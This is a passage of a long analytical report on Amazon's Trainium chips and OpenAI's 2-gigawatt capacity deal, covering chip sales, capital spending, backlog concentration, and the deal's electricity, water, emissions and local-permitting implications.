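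But Bedrock gives Amazon some protection, because Amazon chooses which chips run the models on it. Jassy expects six to eight leading models within two or three years and thinks most companies will use several of them. If he is right, and Amazon's engineers can make those models run well on Trainium, Bedrock could keep the chips in use whichever AI company is ahead.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have alternatives to Amazon's chips. Voltgrid News, relaying the same Bloomberg report, wrote that Anthropic has lined up at least $286 billion of capacity on Google's TPUs and that both companies are developing their own chips. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists at least $389.9 billion of computing commitments. Amazon's $110 billion is 28 percent of that. The $286 billion must include more than firm minimum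 payments, because it and Amazon's $110 billion together exceed Anthropic's total.

Anthropic is unlikely to abandon Trainium quickly because it has minimum payments to make to Amazon. The risk for Amazon is that as Anthropic and OpenAI grow beyond those minimums, they will use Google's chips or their own.

Amazon has named about a dozen smaller customers. In July it said the startups NEURA Robotics and Odyssey were adopting Trainium. It also reported commitments from seven more startups, including the video company TwelveLabs and the coding company Poolside, and from Uber and Pinterest. Uber uses Trainium3 to train the models behind its rides. Bloomberg also named Nasdaq and reported that Amazon is offering discounts and incentives.

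None of these customers has published the size of its order. Amazon has since agreed to take over the optimization technology and team of Decart, one of the seven startups. TrendForce put the price at $7.5 billion. Meta has ordered tens of millions of Graviton cores, but Amazon hasn't announced a Trainium order from it.

Google says nearly 100 customers want its TPUs, EconoTimes reported. Amazon lists only some of its customers, so its list isn't directly comparable with Google's count. A company with many customers can also still depend heavily on one. The Information reported that Anthropic's plan to spend about $200 billion with Google made up more than 40 percent of Google's cloud backlog in the spring.

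### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Amazon has so far only rented out Trainium, but over 2026 it has moved in stages toward selling the chip. In April Jassy wrote that it was "quite possible" Amazon would sell racks of its chips to others. In June DeSantis told a Paris conference that Amazon was in talks with potential buyers. He didn't name them but mentioned growing demand outside the United States for locally controlled computing, according to ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026). In October Jassy gave late 2027 as the date for sales. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reported that he described selling the chips as a multibillion-dollar business.

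According to Voltgrid News's account of a 29 November Bloomberg report, Amazon is testing Trainium in data centers that AWS didn't build, checking that it works with several other companies' networking equipment, and planning to sell complete, ready-to-use systems. Amazon has confirmed only the date and has not announced a buyer, price or order size.

The networking tests matter because AWS designed Trainium for its own buildings and network. A buyer would have to provide and maintain the power, cooling and connections between machines. Governments and companies that want to keep their computing in-house may accept that work, but most AWS customers rent to avoid it.

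Selling would change Amazon's cash flow more than its profit. The table compares selling one gigawatt of equipment with renting it out. It uses the earlier estimates of $18 billion for the cost of the equipment and $6 billion a year in rent after electricity and building costs. It assumes a sale price of $26 billion, about a quarter below what Nvidia charges.

| Per gigawatt | Rent for five years | Rent for six years | Sell |
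| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income after electricity and buildings | $30 billion | $36 billion | $26 billion |
| Equipment | $18 billion | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| Left before staff and other costs | $12 billion | $18 billion | $8 billion |
| The same in today's money, at 10% a year | $4.7 billion | $8.1 billion | $8 billion |

On these numbers, selling is worth about as much as renting for six years, and Amazon gets the money at once instead of waiting nearly three years to recover its spending. Amazon also avoids the risk that the customer leaves or that rents fall. But a renting customer usually buys storage and other AWS services, and the table doesn't include that revenue.

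While Trainium is scarce, every system Amazon sells is one AWS can't rent out. Selling an older chip may ease this tradeoff. Xie and colleagues write that the systems on sale in 2027 will use Trainium3, which would leave more of the new Trainium4 for AWS and for customers such as OpenAI. But outside buyers would get a two-year-old design that does worse per dollar than Nvidia's Vera Rubin in the tests so far, so Amazon would have to price it low.

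OpenAI's commitment makes Amazon's plan to sell Trainium systems for use outside AWS somewhat more credible. A company that buys these systems needs to know that Amazon will still be making the chips and fixing the software in five years, and a contract lasting until about 2034 is good evidence of that. OpenAI's engineers will also find faults that Amazon can fix for everyone. Buyers will learn much less about how well Trainium works outside AWS, because Amazon's engineers will be running the machines OpenAI uses. If OpenAI's capacity builds up slowly, the first buyers may also have little of its experience to go on when sales begin in late 2027.

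If Amazon sold Trainium systems, OpenAI might buy them and put them in its partners' data centers, as it already plans to do with its own chip, Jalapeño. OpenAI would then depend less on AWS. Nothing public suggests that the two companies have discussed such a sale.

### What Amazon is spending

Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026 and has since raised that to about $220 billion, most of it for AWS. It expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. The quarterly figures show how fast the spending is rising:

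| Quarter of 2026 | Cash capital spending | Free cash flow over the previous 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | $43.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Second | $53.1 billion | –$7.6 billion |
| Third | $75.9 billion | –$42.4 billion |

The three quarters add up to about $172 billion, which leaves $48 billion for the fourth. To stay within its own estimate, Amazon has to spend over a third less than it did in the third quarter.

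Amazon's free cash flow doesn't include the $50 billion it paid for its OpenAI shares, because the measure subtracts spending on property and equipment but not investments in other companies. Amazon made all of those payments in the 12 months to September, and including them brings the outflow for that period to about $92 billion. To help cover such costs, Amazon raised $67 billion of long-term debt in the first half of 2026, up from $0.7 billion in the first half of 2025.

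OpenAI's 2 gigawatts are a modest part of the program. They would cost Amazon $66 billion to $86 billion, at $18 billion per gigawatt for equipment and $15 billion to $25 billion per gigawatt for everything else. Over a three-year build-up, that is $22 billion to $29 billion a year, or 10 to 13 percent of what Amazon is spending in 2026.

Amazon isn't short of money, though OpenAI could be. Its operations generated $168.3 billion in cash in the 12 months to September, 29 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon could slow its building program if demand weakened, but not quickly, because it has capital spending planned for the next eight to ten quarters. Investors dislike seeing costs rise while growth slows elsewhere in the company. Herrera noted that Amazon's profit and advertising sales both missed expectations in the same quarter.

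### How much of the backlog is OpenAI's

AWS's backlog more than doubled in nine months, from $244 billion at the end of 2025 (CRN, *Andy Jassy On AWS’ $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy*) to $578 billion in September. It was $364 billion in March, and Chen (2026) reported in *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027* that it reached $496 billion in June.

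OpenAI's $100 billion commitment accounted for 83 percent of the increase in Amazon's backlog in the first quarter, and Anthropic's contract accounted for about the same share of the increase in the second. The backlog grew by another $82 billion in the third quarter, although Amazon announced no single contract that large.

OpenAI's two contracts total $138 billion, or 24 percent of the $578 billion. AWS has already delivered some of the first contract, which makes the real share a little lower. A newer agreement could raise it, since Amazon listed OpenAI again in October among the customers that had signed new agreements, without giving an amount.

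| Customer | Contracts | Share of the $578 billion backlog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $138 billion | 24% |
| Anthropic | $110 billion | 19% |
| Everyone else | $330 billion | 57% |

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore account for about 43 percent of Amazon's backlog. In the spring, when the backlog was smaller, The Information put their share at about half, in a report quoted in Parekh (2026), *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*. AWS has since become less dependent on the two companies together, but it is more dependent on OpenAI than it was before February. Aigazine relayed estimates from the investment bank Jefferies that OpenAI made up 16 percent of Amazon's backlog, 39 percent of Microsoft's and 58 percent of Oracle's. The Amazon estimate evidently predates the expansion, since $38 billion is about 16 percent of a $244 billion backlog.

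A backlog of this kind is weaker than an order the customer has paid for. MZ (2026), who spent most of nine years at Microsoft selling its cloud, pointed out that Amazon held only $24.9 billion of advance payments in June, some of it from Prime subscribers. Even if all of it came from AWS customers, they would have prepaid just 5 percent of the backlog. MZ also wrote that cloud companies rarely insist on collecting a shortfall at the end of a contract and usually use it to bargain over the next one.

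MZ argued from Amazon's filings that most of the revenue will come late. The average remaining life of AWS's contracts rose from 4.0 years in June 2025 to 6.4 years in June 2026, and MZ calculated that the contracts added in that year must average almost eight years. Payments spread evenly over a ten-year contract would arrive after five years on average, so with an average of almost eight, most of the money probably comes near the end.

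This reasoning holds only if Amazon is measuring when the revenue will arrive. If it is measuring how long the contracts have left to run, an eight-year contract with OpenAI and a ten-year contract with Anthropic would produce an average of about eight years, even with equal payments every year. OpenAI's capacity starts in 2027, which is better evidence that its payments come late.

OpenAI's Trainium contract will matter less to AWS's growth over the next two years than to its backlog. Bishop (2026), in *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*, reported Jassy's forecast that AWS will grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. If AWS sells about $176 billion in 2026, 40 percent growth would add $70 billion in 2027 and $98 billion in 2028. Under the payment schedule in the last section, the expansion would provide $2.6 billion of the 2027 increase (about 4 percent) and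 $5.1 billion of the 2028 increase (about 5 percent), so Amazon would need many other customers to grow that fast.

### Two leading customers, both funded by Amazon

Supporters of Trainium can fairly say that OpenAI's commitment answers an old doubt about whether the chip would suit companies other than Anthropic. Until February, Anthropic was the only leading AI company known to depend on Trainium, and it had worked with Annapurna for years. OpenAI signed for 2 gigawatts of Trainium even though it had every large alternative available, including Nvidia, AMD and a chip of its own.

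Amazon's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic weaken that argument. Amazon has paid OpenAI $50 billion, and Herrera reported from Anthropic's prospectus that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more. That is as much as $83 billion for shares in the two companies behind most of Trainium's commitments. Amazon's reported profit also depends on them. In the second quarter it recorded $53.4 billion of other income, mainly gains on its Anthropic investments, which was almost twice its operating income.

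Trainium appears to depend more on OpenAI and Anthropic than AWS or Amazon's chip business as a whole does. The two companies probably account for between two thirds and nine tenths of Trainium commitments. AWS has $330 billion of backlog from other customers, and nearly all of its largest customers use Amazon's Graviton chips.

OpenAI's commitment reduces Amazon's dependence on Anthropic, which is probably the most useful thing it does for the chip business in the near term. If either company loses customers to the other, Amazon still has a large Trainium customer. Amazon would have much less protection in an industry-wide slump, or if both companies used their own chips for new capacity.

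OpenAI can strengthen the case for Trainium by serving its main models on the chip in 2027 and then ordering more without another investment from Amazon. A large order from a company that Amazon hasn't funded would be stronger evidence. Selling Trainium outside AWS will give Amazon its first chance to win such an order from a buyer that doesn't want to rent chips.

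## The electricity that 2 gigawatts requires

Amazon has to find electricity to run the Trainium capacity before OpenAI can use it. At full power, 2 gigawatts would use about 17.5 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 1.7 million American homes. Amazon added almost 4 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, so the commitment equals about six months of its recent building. The harder questions are where Amazon will put the capacity, what kind of power plants will supply it, and who else will bear the costs.

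### Power, energy and load

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. Gigawatts measure power. Terawatt-hours measure energy, and one terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on a household bill. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

- 2 gigawatts × 8,760 hours = 17,520 gigawatt-hours, or about 17.5 terawatt-hours.
- At an average load of 80 percent, the total is about 14 terawatt-hours.

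The 80 percent figure is an assumption. Operators keep some machines in reserve, requests fall at night, and a chip waiting for data from memory draws less power than one doing arithmetic at full speed.

Data centers worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. OpenAI's Trainium capacity would use 2.9 to 3.6 percent of the 2025 total, or 1.4 to 1.8 percent of the 2030 projection. That is a lot for a single contract, but the IEA expects data centers to add about 30 times that amount to their annual use by 2030.

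Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary* equates 131 terawatt-hours of clean electricity a year with the needs of 13 million US homes, or about 10,000 kilowatt-hours per home. At that rate, OpenAI's capacity would use as much electricity as 1.4 million homes if it ran at 80 percent load, and 1.7 million if it ran at full load.

### At the computers or at the site

A data center draws more power than its computers use because it also runs cooling, lighting and electrical equipment. AWS's *Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) Methodology* (2024) defines PUE as the energy a whole facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Amazon reported an average PUE of 1.14 across AWS's data centers in 2025, compared with 1.25 for the public cloud industry.

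OpenAI committed to "approximately 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity", which could mean the power that reaches the computers or the power the site draws from the grid. At a PUE of 1.14, the two readings give different totals:

| If the 2 GW is measured | Power at the computers | Power at the site | Energy a year at full load | At 80% load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the site | 1.75 GW | 2 GW | 17.5 TWh | 14 TWh |
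| At the computers | 2 GW | 2.28 GW | 20 TWh | 16 TWh |

The difference at full load is about 2.5 terawatt-hours a year, enough for about 245,000 homes. New buildings should narrow the difference. AWS's best site had a PUE of 1.04 in 2023, and Amazon expected its newest designs to reach 1.08, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS global data centers achieved PUE of 1.15 in 2023* (2024). At 1.08, a site with 2 gigawatts of computers would draw 2.16 gigawatts.

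PUE is an average over time, so it doesn't determine how large a grid connection the site needs. Cooling takes more power on a hot afternoon than on a winter night, and the connection has to be large enough to supply the higher amount.

The phrase "Trainium capacity" fits slightly better if the 2 gigawatts covers only the computers, but Amazon uses "power capacity" more broadly when it describes its own growth. The estimates below assume 2 gigawatts for the whole site unless they give figures for both readings.

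### How many chips that could run

Amazon hasn't published the power draw of a Trainium3 chip. Before the launch, AWS's vice-president of infrastructure, Prasad Kalyanaraman, indicated that it would exceed 1,000 watts, according to Fierce Network's *AWS is developing a new high-power AI chip*. Data Center Dynamics' *AWS Trainium3 chips likely to consume 1kW of power* quoted him as saying that chips above 1,000 watts need liquid cooling.

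AWS then also built an air-cooled version, which Patel and colleagues expected to hold most of the Trainium3 chips installed in 2026. By Kalyanaraman's rule, each of its chips should draw no more than about 1,000 watts.

The chips use only part of the electricity. The largest Trainium3 server has 144 accelerators, along with 36 Graviton CPUs, 368 switches, memory, drives, network cards and some fans. Nvidia's GB300 gives a rough idea of how much the other equipment adds. The GPU is rated at up to 1,400 watts, and SemiAnalysis's test results imply about 2,100 watts per GPU with the surrounding equipment, or 50 percent more. The same percentage increase for a 1,000-watt Trainium3 chip would bring the total to 1,500 watts per chip.

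The table uses that as the middle case and also allows for a leaner server and a hungrier chip:

| Power per chip, with its share of server and network | Chips if the 2 GW is at the site | Chips if it is at the computers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,250 watts (1,000-watt chip plus 25%) | 1.40 million | 1.60 million |
| 1,500 watts (1,000-watt chip plus 50%) | 1.17 million | 1.33 million |
| 1,800 watts (1,200-watt chip plus 50%) | 0.97 million | 1.11 million |

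Two gigawatts could therefore run between 1 million and 1.6 million Trainium3 chips, most likely 1.2 or 1.3 million. The likely number would fill 8,000 to 9,000 of the largest servers and is close to the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips AWS had installed by February 2026.

Amazon's purchases provide a rough check on the middle case above, which comes to about 1,700 watts per chip including cooling. AWS received more than 2.1 million AI chips in the year to March 2026 and added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, or about 1,900 watts per chip. The real average must have been lower, since the new capacity also powered ordinary servers. The middle case is slightly below this upper limit.

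The number of chips that a gigawatt can power will change with Trainium4. If each chip needs twice as much power as a Trainium3, a gigawatt will power half as many.

### About six months of Amazon's building

CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* (2025) reports that Jassy told investors in October 2025 that AWS had added more than 3.8 gigawatts of power in the previous 12 months. Amazon later reported adding 3.9 gigawatts in calendar year 2025, including more than 1.2 gigawatts in the fourth quarter.

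Amazon would need a little over six months to add 2 gigawatts at its average 2025 pace, or five months at its fourth-quarter pace. But it won't build only for OpenAI. If the build-up takes three years, OpenAI would need about 0.67 gigawatts a year, or 17 percent of what Amazon added in 2025.

Amazon has been less specific about 2026. In July Jassy said that AWS was still on pace to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027, Gerut reported. Amazon doesn't give the total in gigawatts, but its other statements imply a minimum. Jassy said in October 2025 that AWS had doubled its power capacity since 2022. That increase included the 3.8 gigawatts added in the previous year, so AWS must have had more than 7.6 gigawatts by then. Doubling that in two years means adding about 4 gigawatts a year or more.

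In October 2026, AWS was installing one AI accelerator every 14 seconds, a pace of about 2.25 million a year. If each one needs 1,700 watts at the site, AWS is adding about 3.8 gigawatts a year for AI alone.

OpenAI has to share that growth with Anthropic. Amazon has promised the two companies a combined total of up to 7 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, which would take 21 or 22 months to build at the 2025 rate. Millward reported that Jassy could already see deals for hundreds of megawatts or whole gigawatts running into 2029. Amazon can supply 2 gigawatts, but whether it does so on time depends on how it divides new sites among its customers.

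### Anthropic's site in Indiana

Amazon's best-known Trainium site, part of Project Rainier, is near New Carlisle in northern Indiana. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that Amazon planned about 30 buildings there, on 1,200 acres of former farmland. Together they would draw 2.2 gigawatts, slightly more than OpenAI's entire commitment.

Amazon buys the power from the local utility, Indiana Michigan Power. The utility expected its peak demand in Indiana to rise from about 2.8 gigawatts in 2024 to more than 7 gigawatts around 2030, mainly because of data centers. Its existing plants can't meet that increase, and in 2025 it moved to buy an 870-megawatt gas plant in Ohio.

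Growth this fast is risky for the utility's other customers, who could be left with the bill if it builds plants and lines for a data center that closes early. To reduce that risk, Indiana's regulators approved rules in February 2025 that the utility had negotiated with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and consumer advocates. A large new customer must sign for at least 12 years after an initial build-up. It must pay capacity charges on at least 80 percent of the power it reserves, even if it uses less, and a fee if it leaves early. A customer that reserved 2.2 gigawatts would pay for at least 1.76.

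A 12-year power contract lasts longer than OpenAI's eight-year contract with AWS. If Amazon signs a similar power contract for OpenAI's capacity, it will be paying for power into the late 2030s, and it will need another customer for the buildings if OpenAI doesn't renew.

In November 2025 Amazon announced a further 2.4 gigawatts of data centers in northern Indiana, where a different utility, NIPSCO, would supply the power. Amazon agreed to pay for the new power plants and lines the data centers need, plus a fee for using existing ones. NIPSCO's sister company planned to serve the data centers with about 2.6 gigawatts of gas plants and 0.4 gigawatts of batteries.

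### Waiting for the grid

A data center developer usually starts by asking the utility for a connection. The utility studies whether its lines and power plants can handle the load, and tells the developer which upgrades the connection requires and what they will cost. It then builds a substation, where transformers reduce the high voltage of the transmission lines to a level the site can use. The study alone can take a year or more, and the work that follows depends on equipment in short supply.

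Transformers are a common cause of delay. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in 2025, about two and a half years. AWS therefore has to order transformers and reserve connections before it knows who will use them. OpenAI signed in February 2026, so any capacity it gets in 2027 almost certainly relies on power that Amazon had arranged before the deal.

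New power plants take longer still. US plants completed in 2023 typically started operating about five years after their developers applied for a grid connection, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center. The IEA lists grid connection delays and power equipment shortages among the main limits on data center growth. It found that planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the grids there can support.

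Some developers avoid the wait by generating power on site, usually with gas. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has its own gas plant. But small turbines tend to burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour than a large power station, and they pollute the air nearby. In 2025, manufacturers of large turbines were also quoting delivery dates near the end of the decade.

An existing nuclear plant can supply a lot of steady power quickly. Amazon has contracted with Talen Energy for 1,900 megawatts from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania through 2042. That much nuclear capacity, running about 92 percent of the time, would produce 15 terawatt-hours a year, slightly more than OpenAI's 2 gigawatts would use at 80 percent load. Amazon and Talen first planned to connect data centers directly to the plant. Federal regulators rejected an expansion of that plan in November 2024, partly over its effect on the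 grid and other customers, and the companies switched to delivering the power through the grid.

New reactors will come too late for most of OpenAI's contract, which runs until about 2034. Amazon has invested in X-energy, a developer of small modular reactors, and aims to help bring 5 gigawatts of new nuclear power to the US grid by 2039.

Solar and wind farms are much quicker to build but don't run all the time. By Amazon's figures, its carbon-free projects have a capacity of 42 gigawatts and produce 131 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 15 gigawatts. At that ratio, Amazon would need about 5.6 gigawatts of such projects to match a 2-gigawatt site running at full load, plus batteries or other plants for the hours when the projects produce too little.

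Data centers could also get connected sooner by agreeing to use less electricity when the grid is most strained. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., 2025), a Duke University study, estimated that the US grid could take on about 76 gigawatts of new demand if those customers cut their annual use by an average of 0.25 percent. For one site, that is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. OpenAI could pause jobs such as overnight tests and the generation of training data, but pausing a service that customers are using would be harder.

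### Where OpenAI's capacity might go

Amazon and OpenAI have not said where the Trainium capacity will be, and none of the power contracts above has a public connection to OpenAI. AWS could spread capacity for inference over several regions and use whatever power becomes available first, because inference doesn't need a million chips side by side. Training a large model would require a much bigger cluster at one site, or at several sites connected by very fast links.

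The first chips may well go into existing buildings. Patel and colleagues saw the air-cooled Trainium3 server as a way to avoid waiting for liquid-cooled data centers, which were a bottleneck for Amazon's competitors. Amazon's liquid-cooled Trainium3 servers hold more chips but need buildings with plumbing for liquid cooling.

The effects of this deal can't be fully assessed without a location. Depending on the site, the same 2 gigawatts could use scarce water or almost none, and could rely on coal and gas or on nuclear plants.

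### Who pays for the grid

Critics argue that data centers raise other people's electricity bills, partly by leaving them to pay for unused plants and lines, and partly by making demand grow faster than supply, which raises the market price for everyone. Indiana's contract rules address the first problem.

Amazon says it pays "the full costs of electricity" for its US data centers without raising costs for other customers. It bases this on a study it commissioned in 2025 from the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics. The study estimated that a typical 100-megawatt Amazon data center paid its utility about $3.4 million a year more than it cost to serve. At that rate, twenty such data centers, which would equal OpenAI's 2-gigawatt commitment, would pay about $68 million a year more than they cost to serve.

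Even if that is correct, other customers' bills can still go up. Suppose a region's customers need 100 gigawatts of generating capacity and pay $100 a year for each kilowatt. A data center company then needs another 2 gigawatts, which pushes the price up to $105. The company pays the full market price for its capacity, $210 million a year, but the other customers together pay $500 million a year more than before for the same capacity.

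Something like this has happened in PJM, the grid that covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, including Indiana Michigan Power's area. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated that existing and expected data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost of generating capacity for the year starting in June 2025.

Other research supports Amazon's position. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser et al., 2025) compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less where demand grew faster, because utilities could spread the fixed cost of their lines over more sales. But that holds only while the grid has spare capacity. Growth can raise prices once a utility has to build expensive new plants, and the data centers planned for the late 2020s are far larger than those of the early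 2020s.

Amazon's claim is therefore more convincing about the cost of connecting and serving its own sites than about their effect on market prices. New supply would do more to hold down those prices than a higher tariff, so the supply Amazon builds for OpenAI's capacity matters as much as the rates it pays.

### Water

AWS's data centers withdrew 9.4 billion liters of water in 2025, or 0.12 liters for each kilowatt-hour used by the computers. The industry average is 0.84 liters, according to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* (2026). At Amazon's rate, OpenAI's capacity would need 1.5 billion to 2.1 billion liters a year, or 16 to 22 percent of AWS's 2025 withdrawals, depending on its load and where the 2 gigawatts is measured.

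Amazon keeps the figure low by cooling with outside air for most of the year and evaporating water for less than 10 percent of the year. AI chips make this harder because they sit close together and produce so much heat that outside air cannot always remove it. Amazon's new equipment captures the heat at the rack, and the company expects sites with this equipment to need 9 percent less water than its sites with evaporative cooling.

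A global average for water use can hide strain on local supplies. Amazon reported that 22 percent of the withdrawals at its owned and leased data centers were in places with high or extremely high water stress. It aims to return more water than it uses by 2030 and says it is 75 percent of the way there, but restoring a wetland in one river basin doesn't help a town in another. Amazon also says its projects returned 9.4 billion liters in 2025, the same amount it withdrew, so its method evidently doesn't credit all of that water toward the goal.

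Power plants use most of the water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi et al., 2024) estimated that generating electricity for US data centers consumed about 4.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 14 terawatt-hours would take 63 billion liters, at least 30 times what OpenAI's capacity would need for cooling. Solar and wind power use very little water, so the choice of power source affects total water use more than the choice of cooling system.

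Construction can affect water too. The New York Times reported that contractors in New Carlisle had pumped out groundwater to keep the building site dry, and that some neighbors blamed the pumping for problems with their wells. Annual figures for cooling water don't include this groundwater.

### Emissions and clean power

If OpenAI's capacity used 14 terawatt-hours of ordinary grid power a year, it would cause roughly 5 million metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions. This estimate uses a rate of about 0.37 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, derived from the 48 million tons a year that Amazon expects its 42 gigawatts of carbon-free projects to avoid. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi et al., 2024) uses a higher rate of about 0.55 kilograms, because many data centers are in areas that burn a lot of coal and gas. At that rate, the total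 would be nearly 8 million tons.

Amazon replies that it has matched all its electricity with renewable sources for three years in a row. Matching means that the renewable electricity credited to Amazon over a year equals the electricity it used, even if the two were at different times or on different grids. A solar farm's surplus at noon in one state can offset, on paper, a data center running on gas at midnight in another.

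*System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies* (Xu et al., 2024) modeled several ways for companies to buy clean power. Buying enough to match their total annual use had little long-run effect on emissions, because much of the solar and wind capacity that supplied them would have been built anyway. Matching every hour of use with clean power from the same region cut emissions much more, but cost more.

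Under the Talen contract, Amazon takes power from Susquehanna's reactors, which were already running, so other customers have to get power elsewhere, often from gas. Amazon argues that long contracts keep nuclear plants from closing for financial reasons. That was a danger in the 2010s, when cheap gas forced several plants to close, but it is much less likely when power is scarce.

Amazon has done more than most companies to finance new solar and wind farms. It also says it will start reporting what share of the energy powering its operations is carbon-free, which could be a more useful measure than annual matching. But in northern Indiana its growth is leading to new gas plants, and a gas plant built in 2030 will probably still be running long after OpenAI's contract ends.

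### Towns that vote no

A company that has the money and power for a data center still needs permission to build it. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centers, most of which would restrict construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Voters sided against data centers in almost all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents cited utility bills, water and air pollution.

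Measures reach the ballot mostly in places where people are already unhappy, so these results don't reflect national opinion. But a developer needs approval from the particular town that has land next to a transmission line, not from the whole country, and the votes suggest that a town that gets to decide will often refuse.

Supporters point to construction jobs and tax revenue, which can be very large for a small county. But data centers employ few people for their size once they open, and states often offer tax breaks to attract them. Residents can reasonably object to the noise and the new power lines even if Amazon is right about electricity bills.

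For OpenAI, the main risk from local opposition is delay. Amazon can put the first capacity in existing buildings or on sites it has already secured. The later stages, around 2029, are more likely to need land that hasn't yet been approved for data centers.

### Whether efficient chips save electricity

Amazon presents its chips as part of the solution to rising electricity use, reporting that Trainium3 produces more than five times as many tokens per megawatt as Trainium2. That lowers the electricity needed for each answer but not OpenAI's total under this contract, because OpenAI committed to an amount of power rather than an amount of computing.

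If Trainium4 does twice the work per watt of Trainium3, as Garman says, OpenAI would get twice the computing from its 2 gigawatts but use the same amount of electricity. If OpenAI had instead ordered a fixed amount of computing, enough to keep 2 gigawatts of Trainium3 busy at 80 percent load, it could get that computing from 1 gigawatt of Trainium4 and save 7 terawatt-hours a year.

More efficient chips could still reduce electricity use if OpenAI then built less elsewhere. So far OpenAI has instead raised its planned spending on computing, by more than 40 percent between February and July. When the electricity needed for each answer falls by half, total use falls only if people ask for fewer than twice as many answers. Economists call the extra demand that efficiency causes a rebound effect. Altman expects demand to be nearly unlimited at a low enough price, in which case more efficient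 chips would increase electricity use.

The effect of better cooling depends on how the companies measure the 2 gigawatts. If the figure applies to the computers, lowering the PUE from 1.14 to 1.08 would reduce the site's draw by 0.12 gigawatts and save about 1 terawatt-hour a year at full load. If it applies to the whole site, Amazon would use the spare power to run more chips, and the site's draw would stay the same.
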